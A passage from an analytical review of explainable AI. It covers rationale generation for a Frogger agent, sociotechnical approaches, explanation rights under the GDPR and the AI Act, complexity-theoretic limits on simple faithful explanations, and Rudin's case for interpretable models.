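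Páez objects on different grounds. He says that methods that only relate inputs to outputs give "functional understanding", and he compares relying on it to trusting an oracle. A pattern that held in past data may fail when conditions change, and people who know nothing about the mechanism will not expect the failure. He puts LIME in this category, whereas Zerilli treats it as an example to follow. In one demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns this can reject the classifier's reasoning without knowing how the network works, which supports Zerilli.

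It is harder to approve a decision on so little evidence. Zerilli discusses a medical system that associates asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The likely reason is that doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, so the association doesn't mean that they need less care. A doctor who knew only that the system relied on asthma couldn't tell whether to follow its advice. Zerilli accepts that people need more than a short explanation when a correlation makes no sense to them, when a system malfunctions, or when the short explanation doesn't predict reliably.

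He also concedes that an explanation can't always be both short and predictive. If many inputs contribute equally to a decision, a short list will not predict it and a full list will be too long to follow. So his claim about "many cases" depends on how often short descriptions work. In one encouraging result he cites, researchers needed only age and number of previous convictions to predict the scores of a criminal risk tool that used 137 variables. As far as he knew, though, the tool was not a neural network.

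### Explaining an agent that plays Frogger

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) takes the reader-first approach almost to its limit. The researchers trained a neural network to explain the moves of a software agent in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The agent learned by trial and error how much reward to expect from each move. Its literal reason for any move would be that the move had the highest expected value, which tells most people very little. The researchers wanted the explanation a human player would give for the same move.

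In the first phase, 12 people played the game while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of actions and reasons. The researchers used these to write a grammar that generated many more sentences in the same style. They then trained a network of the kind used for machine translation to turn the state of the game and the chosen move into a sentence. On three test maps, between 69% and 80% of its sentences matched the grammar rule for the situation, compared with 17% to 20% when always choosing the most common rule. The sentences therefore usually suited the situation, but they may not have matched the agent's reasons, because the grammar was based on what human players said.

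The researchers then showed 53 people videos of three robots in a survival scenario based on the game. One gave the network's reasons, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, but this was a weak comparison because neither of the others gave a reason in words. One participant liked that robot because "he felt like a friend rather than a robot", which describes its manner rather than what the participant had understood.

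In the second phase, described in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected over 2,000 pairs from 60 players and trained two versions of the explainer on them, without a grammar. The focused-view version received a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog, which was all the agent needed to play well. The complete-view version received the whole board. For a move to the left, the focused version produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log," while the complete version produced a longer account of which logs would arrive in time.

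A group of 128 people rated both versions above reasons picked randomly from the players' recordings but below the best human ones. Another 65 people compared the two versions directly. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the agent with the complete version, while 15 had more confidence with the focused version. Most also preferred the complete version for explaining a robot's mistakes (46 to 17) and its unexpected actions (45 to 18). Several said the complete version showed long-term planning.

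These results support part of the case for putting the reader first. A computer can produce fitting reasons in plain language, and people without technical training find them useful and can say why. Most people chose the longer reasons, which suggests that readers don't simply want brevity, but some liked the shorter ones because they were easier to follow.

The results are much weaker evidence of understanding. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, which uses the project to introduce a wider programme on the social setting of AI, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) write that they expected the complete version to use information "that the algorithm is not considering". This longer explanation could therefore credit the agent with plans based on parts of the screen it never used. The two explanations accompanied the same moves, yet one inspired far more confidence than the other, which is the effect Herman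 feared.

The moves in the second phase's videos came from human players, who could see the whole screen, so the participants were not judging explanations of an agent's decisions. The longer reasons may have suited the players' moves better than they would have suited the agent's. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone could predict what the agent would do next. Such a test would separate understanding from approval, and Kulesza and colleagues ran one on their music recommender.

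### Are these explanations only justifications?

Critics can say that the Frogger system never explains anything because, in Freiesleben and König's terms, it gives good reasons for a move instead of the actual reasons. Its designers largely agree. The 2017 paper says that its rationalizations need not reflect the true decision process, and the 2019 paper says much the same of its rationales. The designers defend the approach by arguing that people also invent plausible reasons for their own behaviour, and that others accept these as some insight into their minds. They also recommend adding more technical explanations where accuracy matters.

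The comparison with people won't satisfy Freiesleben and König, who want a higher standard for AI. A better reply is that readers sometimes need a justification. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a distinction between asking how a system arrived at a prediction and asking why we should believe it. If a network flags a tumour as malignant, a doctor can check the features it points to against medical knowledge. If those features indicate cancer, they are good evidence for the diagnosis even if the network relied on something else. But the doctor has still learned nothing about whether to trust the network with the next patient.

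Zerilli's reply is stricter, since he would accept a justification only if it also predicted the system's behaviour. He adds that supervised learning systems are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives, so people can take their reasons in good faith. He overlooks the motives of whoever chooses the explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can attribute a decision to an irrelevant or more acceptable feature. A bank that had refused the applicant because of her postcode could instead cite her debt, which is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan. She might accept that reason, pay off the debt and never learn that she had grounds to complain.

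## The case for designing explanations around people and institutions

If a bank refuses an applicant because of her postcode but blames her debt, she needs somebody outside the bank who can check what the model did, and a way to get the decision changed. A clearer letter wouldn't help her, and neither would a more faithful description of the model that the bank kept to itself. Supporters of the sociotechnical view conclude from cases like this that the right balance between interpretability and completeness depends on who is asking, what they can do with the answer, and who controls what they receive, so nobody can find that balance by studying the model alone.

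### Coal mines, group software and a critique of AI

The sociotechnical approach began with research on work. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, described how mechanisation changed work in British coal mines. Small teams of miners had organised themselves and done the whole job together. The new system divided the job between specialised groups on different shifts, which broke up the cooperation that miners relied on in difficult and dangerous conditions. Trist and Bamforth argued that the technology and the social organisation of the work had to fit each other. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020) describes the approach today as looking for sustainable relations among people, technology, tasks and organisation.

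Computer scientists faced the same problem when they built software for groups of people. In 2000 Mark Ackerman called it the sociotechnical gap, which *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) explains as the distance between the social needs a system has to meet and those its technology can meet. People's needs shift as a situation develops, while software is, in Ackerman's words, "rigid and brittle".

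Ackerman wanted designers to understand the gap and to look for "first-order approximations", which are partial solutions with known trade-offs. He didn't expect them to close the gap permanently. He also described "palliatives", such as education, which change how people see a system without changing the system.

A third influence, critical technical practice, came from within AI. The AI researcher Phil Agre proposed it in his 1997 book *Computation and Human Experience*. Researchers identify the central assumptions of their field, look for what those assumptions push to the margins, and build technology that puts it at the centre. Agre used the method to challenge the then dominant idea of intelligence as abstract reasoning, and argued for studying how agents act in real situations. Ehsan and Riedl later applied his method to explainable AI.

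### Four debates about explainability

Gerlings and her co-authors reviewed how researchers had addressed the need for explainable AI. They searched seven databases for publications from 2016 to 2020 that used the terms "xAI", "explainable AI" or "explainable artificial intelligence", and found 221. They discarded papers that reported only the technical performance of a method, followed citations to find others, and analysed 64. One of the three researchers read every paper and recorded its main ideas, and all three grouped these ideas into four debates.

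Gerlings and colleagues found six reasons in the literature for needing explanations: to build trust, comply with the law, act responsibly, hold someone accountable, reduce bias, and check that models and explanations are valid. These reasons overlap, but a method that serves one may fail another. For example, an explanation of a single refusal might reassure a customer without satisfying a regulator. Their review found no significant empirical study showing that explainable AI could meet regulators' needs.

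The paper calls the second debate the "completeness vs. interpretability dilemma" and describes it as a trade-off between a correct explanation and a good one. This wording equates completeness with correctness, although the explanation "income too low" is correct and far from complete. The paper predicts that the debate will continue, and says that the right level of sophistication depends on the reader's expertise. It also calls for experiments on whether a less interpretable explanation could meet some people's needs without becoming "suggestive".

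The third debate is about how people explain things. Some researchers start from psychology and philosophy, while others start from whatever they can extract from a model. Both groups tend to write about a generic "user". Few of the papers consider how much different readers know about AI, and fewer still consider how their needs differ. The fourth debate is about techniques, from models simple enough to read to post-hoc tools such as LIME and SHAP.

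Gerlings and colleagues recommend that researchers study explanations as a whole and combine their "factual" and "storytelling" aspects. For the refused applicant, the facts would be her scores with and without each change, and the story would be that she has to both raise her income and reduce her debt. Anyone with access to the model can check this story against the scores. The review doesn't describe how to combine the two aspects or give evidence that the combination works better than either alone.

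It is also weak evidence that researchers neglect the social side of explanation. The authors read the papers "with a sociotechnical lens in mind", so they were looking for this gap. They also left the word "interpretable" out of their search, so they probably missed some relevant work. Their finding that the literature rarely distinguishes between readers is more reliable because someone else could check it against the same 64 papers.

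### Explanations that invite doubt

Ehsan and Riedl begin by asking "explainable to whom?", a question they think researchers often don't ask. An engineer and a passenger need different explanations from the same self-driving car. Using Agre's method, they identify a central assumption of explainable AI, that explainability is a property of the model. They suggest it may instead belong to the person interpreting the model, or arise between person and model when that person acts.

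Ehsan and Riedl question a second assumption, that a good explanation leads people to accept the system's output. Designers who want to build trust usually try to make the output seem plausible. Since every model makes mistakes, Ehsan and Riedl suggest that some explanations should encourage reasonable scepticism. In their work with radiologists at a large US hospital, for example, an AI system sets the order in which doctors read scans. If the order is wrong, an emergency patient may have to wait. An explanation that always encouraged the doctors to accept the order would make this mistake harder to catch.

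The bank could therefore show its loan officers the two main factors behind each score and note that the model has no information about job offers or recent salary changes. This short explanation would still omit most of the model's workings, but officers would know where to look for a reason to disagree. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly ask explainers to say where an approximation fails. Ehsan and Riedl add that the people who use a system should help decide which failures matter. They recommend participatory design, in which users take part in design decisions, and value-sensitive design, in which designers study the values of everyone affected and the conflicts between those values.

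Ehsan and Riedl offer no test of their proposal for explanations that encourage reflection. They ask how anyone could evaluate such explanations and which tasks call for reflection instead of acceptance, and say the answers aren't apparent without work alongside the communities concerned. They warn that this work takes a lot of time and needs support at several levels of an organisation. Too much doubt is also a risk, since a doctor who doubted every correct recommendation would gain nothing from the system.

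### Showing what colleagues did

Most explanation methods are designed for one person using one machine. Ehsan and Riedl describe an engineer who has to decide how much cloud computing capacity to buy. Buying too little may crash the company's services, and buying too much wastes money. An AI system recommends an amount and explains it with past usage data. Ehsan and Riedl doubt that this is enough for someone who has to answer to several other teams, and suggest that the system also show what those teams think of the recommendation.

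Ehsan and other co-authors developed this idea into "social transparency", which means showing users who did what with the system's earlier recommendations, when, and why. They later had a chance to try it at a technology company they call SalesCorp. The company had spent $5 million on Kuro, a system that recommended prices for deals usually worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro was 90% accurate by the company's measure, and it showed its confidence and the three most important factors behind each price. But only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful, or about 2 in every 1,000 sellers.

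The researchers held two workshops with 28 participants each, including engineers, managers and designers. The participants first listed 19 topics that might explain the problem and then reduced them to six. Three were technical: the data, the model, and the explanations it generates. The other three were social: trust in the AI, whether people could act on its explanations, and the values of the organisation and its staff. Interviews and further exercises with the sellers then revealed several obstacles that a better account of the model would not have removed:

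- Junior sellers thought of Kuro as "godlike" and didn't feel able to disagree with it, so they avoided using it. Senior sellers ignored it because they thought they knew better.
- Sellers didn't know what to do with the confidence figure. One asked, "Confidence with respect to what?"
- Overriding a price led to audits and escalations, and junior sellers didn't know how large a change the company would accept.
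- Sellers worked in teams and walked over to colleagues for advice, but the designers had built Kuro for one person at a time.

The researchers started with a shared spreadsheet. When Kuro recommended a borderline price, sellers recorded whether they had accepted it and gave a tweet-length reason. The sheet had more than 400 entries within a week, and engagement with Kuro rose to 42%. SalesCorp then built the same information into the software, next to the existing technical explanation, and engagement reached 87%. Sellers said they understood Kuro better because they could see its recommendations in the context of other people's decisions.

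This was a before-and-after comparison in one company, with no control group. A year of interviews and workshops alone may have increased interest in Kuro. Engagement is also a poor measure of understanding, because a junior seller who copies a senior colleague's mistake counts as engaged. The published results don't show whether sellers set better prices or became better at spotting Kuro's errors. They do support the narrower claim that the value of Kuro's technical explanations depended on more than the model and the explanations themselves, since the explanations stayed on the screen throughout while their value to the sellers changed a great deal.

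Social transparency adds information about the larger system of people and software, such as which recommendations experienced sellers usually reject. A colleague's note with this information may help a seller predict what will happen to a deal, but it doesn't explain how Kuro calculated the price, either.

Ehsan and colleagues found related needs in a second case, a prototype that analysed the Facebook posts of consenting mental health patients. They report results from interviews with 13 people and focus groups with another 13. Therapists, psychiatrists and social workers wanted different information from the same posts. They also wanted to know how others on the treatment team had used it, since a therapist who saw that a psychiatrist had ignored a warning might not know whether to act on the warning. Clinicians had other worries that had little to do with explanation. They feared liability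 if they saw a warning but could not respond, and they expected some patients to censor their posts once they knew that a clinician was reading them.

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which covers systems that support medical decisions, warns that a system with explanations might narrow the gap no more than one without them, or than the basic reasoning clinicians already use. It recommends comparing the needs of the people involved with the particular setting in which they will use the system.

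### Four readers of one loan decision

Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, give a sociological reason why one explanation rarely suits everybody. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who treated fields such as law, science and medicine as separate systems of communication, each with its own criteria. In his theory, communication consists of information that someone selects, an "utterance" that gives it a form, and an observer's understanding of it. An explainer controls only the first two. A court might read a loan refusal letter and ask whether the bank acted lawfully, while the bank's risk team might read the same letter and ask whether the customer would have repaid. Keenan and Sokol consider communication successful if the observing system can accept or reject the information with enough confidence. A false but convincing letter could pass this test, so the theory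 is more useful for identifying audiences than for judging explanations.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, turn the same concern into three questions for designers: who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. The answers vary with people's goals. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023) mentions goals such as finding faults in a model, making better decisions with its help, and auditing it for bias. In the bank example, at least four people have a reason to ask about the same refusal.

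| Reader | What they must be able to do | What they need | What the bank may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Reapply, correct a mistake or contest the refusal | The data used about her, the deciding factors, and a change that would be enough | The formula and other customers' cases |
| Loan officer | Follow the score or overrule it | What the model doesn't know, where it tends to be wrong, and how past overrides turned out | Most of the model's inner workings |
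| Auditor | Find unlawful or unfair patterns | Records of many decisions, the training data, and a way to rerun the model | Simplified wording |
| Developer | Find and repair faults | Full technical detail, including results that look absurd | Advice for customers |

The applicant alone may need two different explanations. She needs a target for her income and debt if she wants to reapply, and the figures the bank used if she wants to contest the refusal. If the bank's records include a loan she has already paid off, advice to cut her debt would reflect the model accurately but wouldn't help her, because the mistake is in the data.

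The loan officer has to know what information the model lacks, but not how it calculates the score. For example, the applicant may have signed a contract for a better-paid job, which the model can't take into account if the bank never collects that information. Knowing this helps the officer only if she has the authority to overrule the score. If every override leads to an audit, as it did at SalesCorp, she may let a bad decision stand however well the bank explains it. A record of what colleagues did would be more useful if it included results. Knowing that they approved 50 similar applicants against the model's advice is of little use to her unless she also knows that 45 of them repaid.

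Even accurate explanations of individual decisions are of limited use to the auditor. Suppose he takes 1,000 refused applications, changes only the postcode on each, and finds that 120 would now score 0.70 or more. That is strong evidence that postcodes affect lending. Yet the bank could have accurately told all 120 applicants that their debt had lowered their scores. The auditor can find the pattern only because he can rerun the model on many cases.

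The developer needs the most detail and can handle it best. The bank's two published rules may satisfy an applicant, but the developer would want to examine the decisions that the rules mispredict, because those decisions may reveal a fault.

Omitting the effect of postcodes would therefore not matter to an officer deciding whether a new salary was high enough, but it would prevent the auditor from doing his job. It would also deprive the applicant of grounds to complain, which the bank may prefer, and the bank writes all four explanations.

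### The conflict of interest in law

European data protection law addresses this conflict. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may still make such decisions in some circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, and legal scholars have argued for years about whether it is binding. Recital 63 adds that people's right of access to their data should not harm trade secrets, although official guidelines say that companies can't use this as a reason to refuse information.

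In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts what they thought of the explanations that current methods produce. The researchers trained a model on German credit data, with 81.5% accuracy, and invented a bank that used it to refuse loans. They contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a valid questionnaire, and six gave interviews of about half an hour. In the questionnaire, each expert took the role of the bank's legal consultant and judged three types of explanation for two refused customers. The model had correctly identified one customer as high-risk and misjudged the other.

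Every expert saw a SHAP chart of how the model worked overall, plus two of three explanations of the individual decision. The first was a SHAP chart for that customer. The second, from a method called DiCE, listed altered applications that the model would have accepted. The third, from a method called LORE, gave one rule that accounted for the refusal and another that would have led to a loan.

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to follow and short of relevant information. One said in an interview that the pictures were unclear "even [to] me, who has read a paper or two". The overall SHAP chart did worst, because it contained no information about the individual customer. A small majority of the experts thought that DiCE's altered applications would help a customer contest a refusal, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair.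 One wrote that such an explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" because she learns how to improve her chances, but couldn't see how it would help in assessing the risk of discrimination. The answers were much the same whether or not the model had judged the customer correctly.

State and colleagues identify two trade-offs in the experts' comments. The first is between how much information an explanation contains and how easy it is to understand. They suggest layered explanations, in which a customer sees a short version first and can ask for more. The second is between the rights and interests of the bank and those of the customer. More detail might help the customer challenge a refusal, but it might also help someone reverse-engineer the bank's model. Layers don't resolve this trade-off, because the bank still decides what the deepest layer contains. Oversight by an independent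 body, another suggestion from the interviews, would address it more directly.

The experts disagreed about how serious the conflict is. None raised concerns about it in the questionnaires. In the interviews, some saw no danger to the bank's competitive interests, while another saw "conflicts in many dimensions". The reassuring answers are hard to interpret because State and colleagues told participants to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, which removed the most obvious way for a bank to exploit its position. The researchers acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that the sample was small and relied on their own professional network, and that some questions were leading. The study is useful for identifying possible problems, but not for estimating how common they are or what most lawyers think.

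The EU's Court of Justice addressed the trade-off between interpretable and complete explanations in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, but it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

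If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and settles the dispute.

On this reading of the law, a bank couldn't satisfy an applicant by publishing all its parameters, and it couldn't send her a plausible story about factors it hadn't used. It could tell her, briefly and truthfully, how far a typical income, a typical debt or both together would have raised her score. She still couldn't tell from those figures whether the bank treats people from her area fairly. The experts in State and colleagues' study made a similar complaint about DiCE. A short explanation may satisfy her right to information but leave the question of discrimination to someone with wider access.

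Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. It covers the main elements of the decision and the system's role in the decision-making procedure. Explaining that role goes beyond the model, since an honest explanation would have to cover whether a member of staff reviewed the score and could have overruled it. State and colleagues left Article 86 out of their study because the Act was still a draft when they designed the study, and the draft at first included no such right.

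### When context becomes an excuse

A bank could use the sociotechnical view to justify leaving information out of its explanations. Its lawyers might argue that explanations should give people what they can act on, so letters to customers should omit postcodes, which customers can't easily change. They might add that customers preferred the shorter letter, since user testing can favour whichever explanation draws the fewest complaints. Each step resembles something the view's supporters have said, yet the result would hide possible discrimination. If the right explanation always depends on context, a bank that gets to describe the context can excuse almost any omission.

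The lawyers' argument relies on a narrow idea of what people can do. Contesting a decision is also an action, and a customer can contest the use of her postcode without moving house. Someone other than the bank, such as a legislator, a court or the customers themselves, therefore has to decide what an explanation must enable its readers to do. This is a practical reason to use the participatory methods that Ehsan and Riedl recommend. It is also why the Court's rule on trade secrets matters, since that rule takes the final decision about secrecy away from the company.

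Context also doesn't affect whether a statement about the model is true. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) proposes evaluating the technical correctness of an explanation separately from the social effectiveness of its delivery. Under this scheme, a new way of generating a familiar type of explanation needs only technical checks, while a new type of explanation or a new way of communicating it also needs user tests. The bank could shorten or reword its letters for different readers, but a letter that named the wrong factor would fail the technical check even if customers liked it.

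Suppose a bank sends 1,000 refused applicants letters advising them what to change. An auditor could alter their applications as the letters advise and rerun the model. If 930 now reach the approval score of 0.70, the other 70 applicants received false advice. The auditor could then change only the postcodes to check whether they affect the score even though the letters never mention them. Together, these tests would catch false advice and important omissions without requiring every customer to read a full account of the model.

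This protection depends on someone doing the audit. Where no outsider has access to the model, a bank can describe its customers' needs however it likes, and the sociotechnical view protects customers less than a rule that every explanation must come with a list of its inaccuracies. Supporters of this view therefore have to show that the institutions they rely on exist and have the necessary powers.

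*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) accepts that mapping the sociotechnical gap may help researchers see tensions more systematically, but argues that human-centred reforms are unlikely to repair a fundamentally flawed framework. It argues that having experts check the explanations would leave the underlying problem in place. This objection is serious where a bank relies on unfaithful post-hoc explanations, because better procedures for delivering them won't make them true. Rudin's advice to use an inherently interpretable model would address the cause of that fault.

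The objection is weaker against the parts of the sociotechnical view that don't depend on explanation methods. One lawyer told State and colleagues that the main concern would be an efficient procedure, whether or not anyone could understand the rules. If the bank had to let a loan officer with the authority to reverse a refusal reconsider it within a week, the applicant could present her new employment contract without knowing anything about the model, though the officer would still need to know that the score didn't reflect the contract.

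## Whether an explanation can be both simple and complete

Some models have explanations that are both short and complete. Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and either has no debt or has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower can't. That sentence describes the model completely, because a reader can use it to work out the decision for all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no inputs.

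The lender may still prefer a shorter rule, "approve if income is high". This gives the model's decision for seven of the eight combinations, so its fidelity is 87.5% if each combination counts once. It fails only for applicants with a high income, a debt and no guarantor. But some combinations are more common than others, as in these two invented towns:

| Applicant | Model | Short rule | Share in Town A | Share in Town B |
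|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income (four combinations) | Refuse | Refuse | 50% | 30% |
| High income, no debt (two combinations) | Approve | Approve | 38% | 20% |
| High income, debt, guarantor | Approve | Approve | 10% | 10% |
| High income, debt, no guarantor | Refuse | Approve | 2% | 40% |

The same rule and model agree for 98% of applicants in Town A and 60% in Town B. The rule does even worse for refused applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation. In Town B, the lender refuses 70 of every 100 applicants, and the rule wrongly implies that 40 of those 70 should have received a loan.

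A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it. A developer who tested the rule on artificial applications, with every combination equally common, would report 87.5% for both towns. LIME also works from artificial variants, so a good match on those doesn't guarantee a good match on real customers. Fidelity can also change over time. If guarantors become scarce in a recession, more applicants will fall into the group the rule gets wrong.

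### Why a much simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong

The lender could avoid these errors by publishing the longer sentence. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, examines when errors are unavoidable. Rao treats an AI system and its explanation as two functions, each of which turns inputs into outputs, and measures their simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function. If K(*f*) is the complexity of the system and K(*g*) that of the explanation, the Complexity Gap Theorem states:

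If K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c*, then *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one input *x*.

The constant *c* depends only on the choice of programming language. To prove the theorem, suppose the simpler explanation gave the same output as the system for every input. The two would then be the same function, so the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the system's output. The system's complexity, K(*f*), could then be no larger than the explanation's, K(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

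The proof applies to trees, formulas and written rules, but it requires the explanation to give an output for every input. It therefore doesn't cover a letter that tells one applicant what would have gotten her loan approved.

The theorem also compares functions, not the sizes of the files that store them. If the lender trained a network with a million parameters and it learned to follow the original sentence exactly, K(*f*) would still be small and the sentence would be a perfect explanation. So a large network may still have a short, complete explanation. Developers usually can't calculate whether one exists, because there is no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity.

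The theorem also doesn't establish how often the explanation and the system differ. They might disagree on one input in a billion, or only on inputs that never occur. A simpler explanation can therefore have an average error of zero, although Rao claims that it must be above zero. For example, the short rule's average error would be zero if nobody with a high income, a debt and no guarantor ever applied.

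Rao also claims that nearly all random functions, whose outputs follow no pattern, differ on at least a quarter of inputs from any explanation even slightly shorter than a full list of their answers. This is false as stated. A program could store the correct answers for 60% of the inputs and answer "yes" to the rest. It would be wrong on about half of the rest, or about 20% of all inputs, and would be only about 60% as long as the full list. Rao's proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the full length.

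Rao also concludes that explanations of smooth models, whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, grow exponentially with the number of inputs. One way to explain such a model is to divide each input into ten steps and list an output for every combination, which takes 100 entries for two inputs and ten billion for ten. Some smooth models do need explanations this long, but a weighted sum of ten inputs is also smooth and fits on one line. Explanations can also be shorter because they only have to be accurate where real cases occur. In Rao's example, a model has 1,000 inputs but its data vary in only about ten independent ways, so the length of its explanation depends on about ten dimensions instead of 1,000.

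Program length is also a poor guide to how hard something is for people. A national train timetable contains far more information than a short program that scrambles passwords, yet most travellers can look up a train, and hardly anyone could work out the program's output by hand.

These limits affect Rao's policy conclusion that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Legislators would have to restrict the models, set a tolerable level of error, or give up on understandable explanations. The conclusion holds if "negligible" means no error on any possible input. But the theorem doesn't rule out a law that allows one wrong prediction per 100 real applicants. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may require the impossible for complex models, but "sufficient transparency", the phrase Rao quotes, requires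 less than a perfect summary.

### A limit that includes the system's performance

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* takes account of how difficult the system's task is and how well the system does it. It argues that four conditions can't all hold: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. For an input *x* and its correct output *y*, the paper proves that

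−log Q(*y* | *x*) + L|*e*| + 2 log(L|*e*| + 1) ≥ C(*y* | *x*) + *c*

Q(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the system gives to the correct output. The first term shrinks as this probability rises, so it is small when the system performs well. The explanation *e* has |*e*| characters, and L is the largest number of bits needed to store a character, which is 7 for basic English text. C(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input, and represents the complexity of the environment. The third term is a small correction, and *c* is a constant. The inequality also holds on average over many inputs.

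The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer reconstruct the probability that the system gives to each possible output. A standard coding method assigns shorter codes to likelier outputs, so about −log Q(*y* | *x*) more bits are enough to identify the correct output. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces this output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

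Suppose the shortest program for a correct answer is a million bits long, and a good system leaves 100,000 bits of surprise. Ignoring the small terms, a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on this one question would take at least 900,000 bits, or about 129,000 characters, the length of a short book. If the program is 10,000 bits long and the surprise is 1,000 bits, the minimum is about 1,300 characters, which fit on one page. The inequality therefore rules out a readable explanation only if the correct output is very complex and the system predicts it well.

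That complexity must also come from something other than chance. Describing the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses usually takes about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible predictor has a total surprisal of 1,000 bits, so "Every toss has an even chance" is a short and completely faithful explanation of an ideal predictor. The paper notes this and constructs a contrasting case in which the correct output is one fixed string with no short description. A system that predicts the string well must contain it, and so must any completely faithful explanation of the system. Language models may be in a similar position when they recall large numbers of arbitrary facts.

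The result is uninformative for a single yes-or-no decision, because a tiny program can print "approve" or "refuse", so C(*y* | *x*) is never more than a small constant. Whether a bank can explain its loan decisions briefly and faithfully depends on the bank's model and can't be determined from this inequality.

The demand for complete faithfulness is also severe. An explanation must determine the probability of every output to any desired precision, and the paper leaves approximate explanations, such as those that are 99% accurate, to future research. It places no limit on computing time, so even an explanation short enough to satisfy the inequality could take centuries to apply. Using length as a measure of interpretability is easier to defend, because the paper assumes only that very long explanations, such as a full list of a network's parameters, are unreadable.

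The argument is weakest where it applies the inequality to real tasks, because nobody can measure the average complexity of good answers in conversation. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* infers from the poor quality of computer-written text before large language models that this complexity is high, and calls this a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, the paper's advice follows for chatbots: explanations should cover the behaviour that matters for the application, and regulators should design rules on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

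### Using a model that is its own explanation

Rudin draws a different conclusion from the same kind of argument. She writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, making the original unnecessary. If the lender's million-parameter network follows a one-sentence rule exactly, the lender can use the rule instead. If no readable rule matches the network, some applicants will receive false explanations. She therefore advises using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Disclosing an error rate wouldn't satisfy her, because people still couldn't tell whether the explanation was wrong about their own case.

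Zerilli's example of a misleading explanation that cites race resembles a real case. The news organisation ProPublica used a model that included race to approximate COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only factors that correlate with race, rather than race itself. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions". An interpretable tool would have let both sides check which factors it used.

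An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so neither explains why the model labeled the photograph as it did.

Readable models have practical advantages too. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and allow for it. A simple model also leaves less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, so if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of the questionnaires will contain an error.

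All this would matter less if interpretable models made many more wrong decisions. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful columns, such as income and debt. She criticises a well-known chart of the trade-off from the US defence research agency DARPA because its designers didn't base it on any data. Her main evidence against the trade-off comes from two cases:

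- **Reoffending.** A model with three short rules, which use only age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.
- **Power failures in New York.** Different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved predictions much more. The most accurate models they found were simple ones.

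The power-grid case shows that comparing models on a fixed dataset overlooks how interpretable models can help developers improve the data. But Rudin took part in that project herself, and two successes don't show how often interpretable models succeed. She says she has never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but accepts that one might exist. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise calls it "unclear" that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

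She also identifies a commercial obstacle that better algorithms can't remove. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but few customers would pay for three rules that they could copy onto a card. She thinks removing this obstacle will take a change in policy.

### Where interpretable models match black boxes

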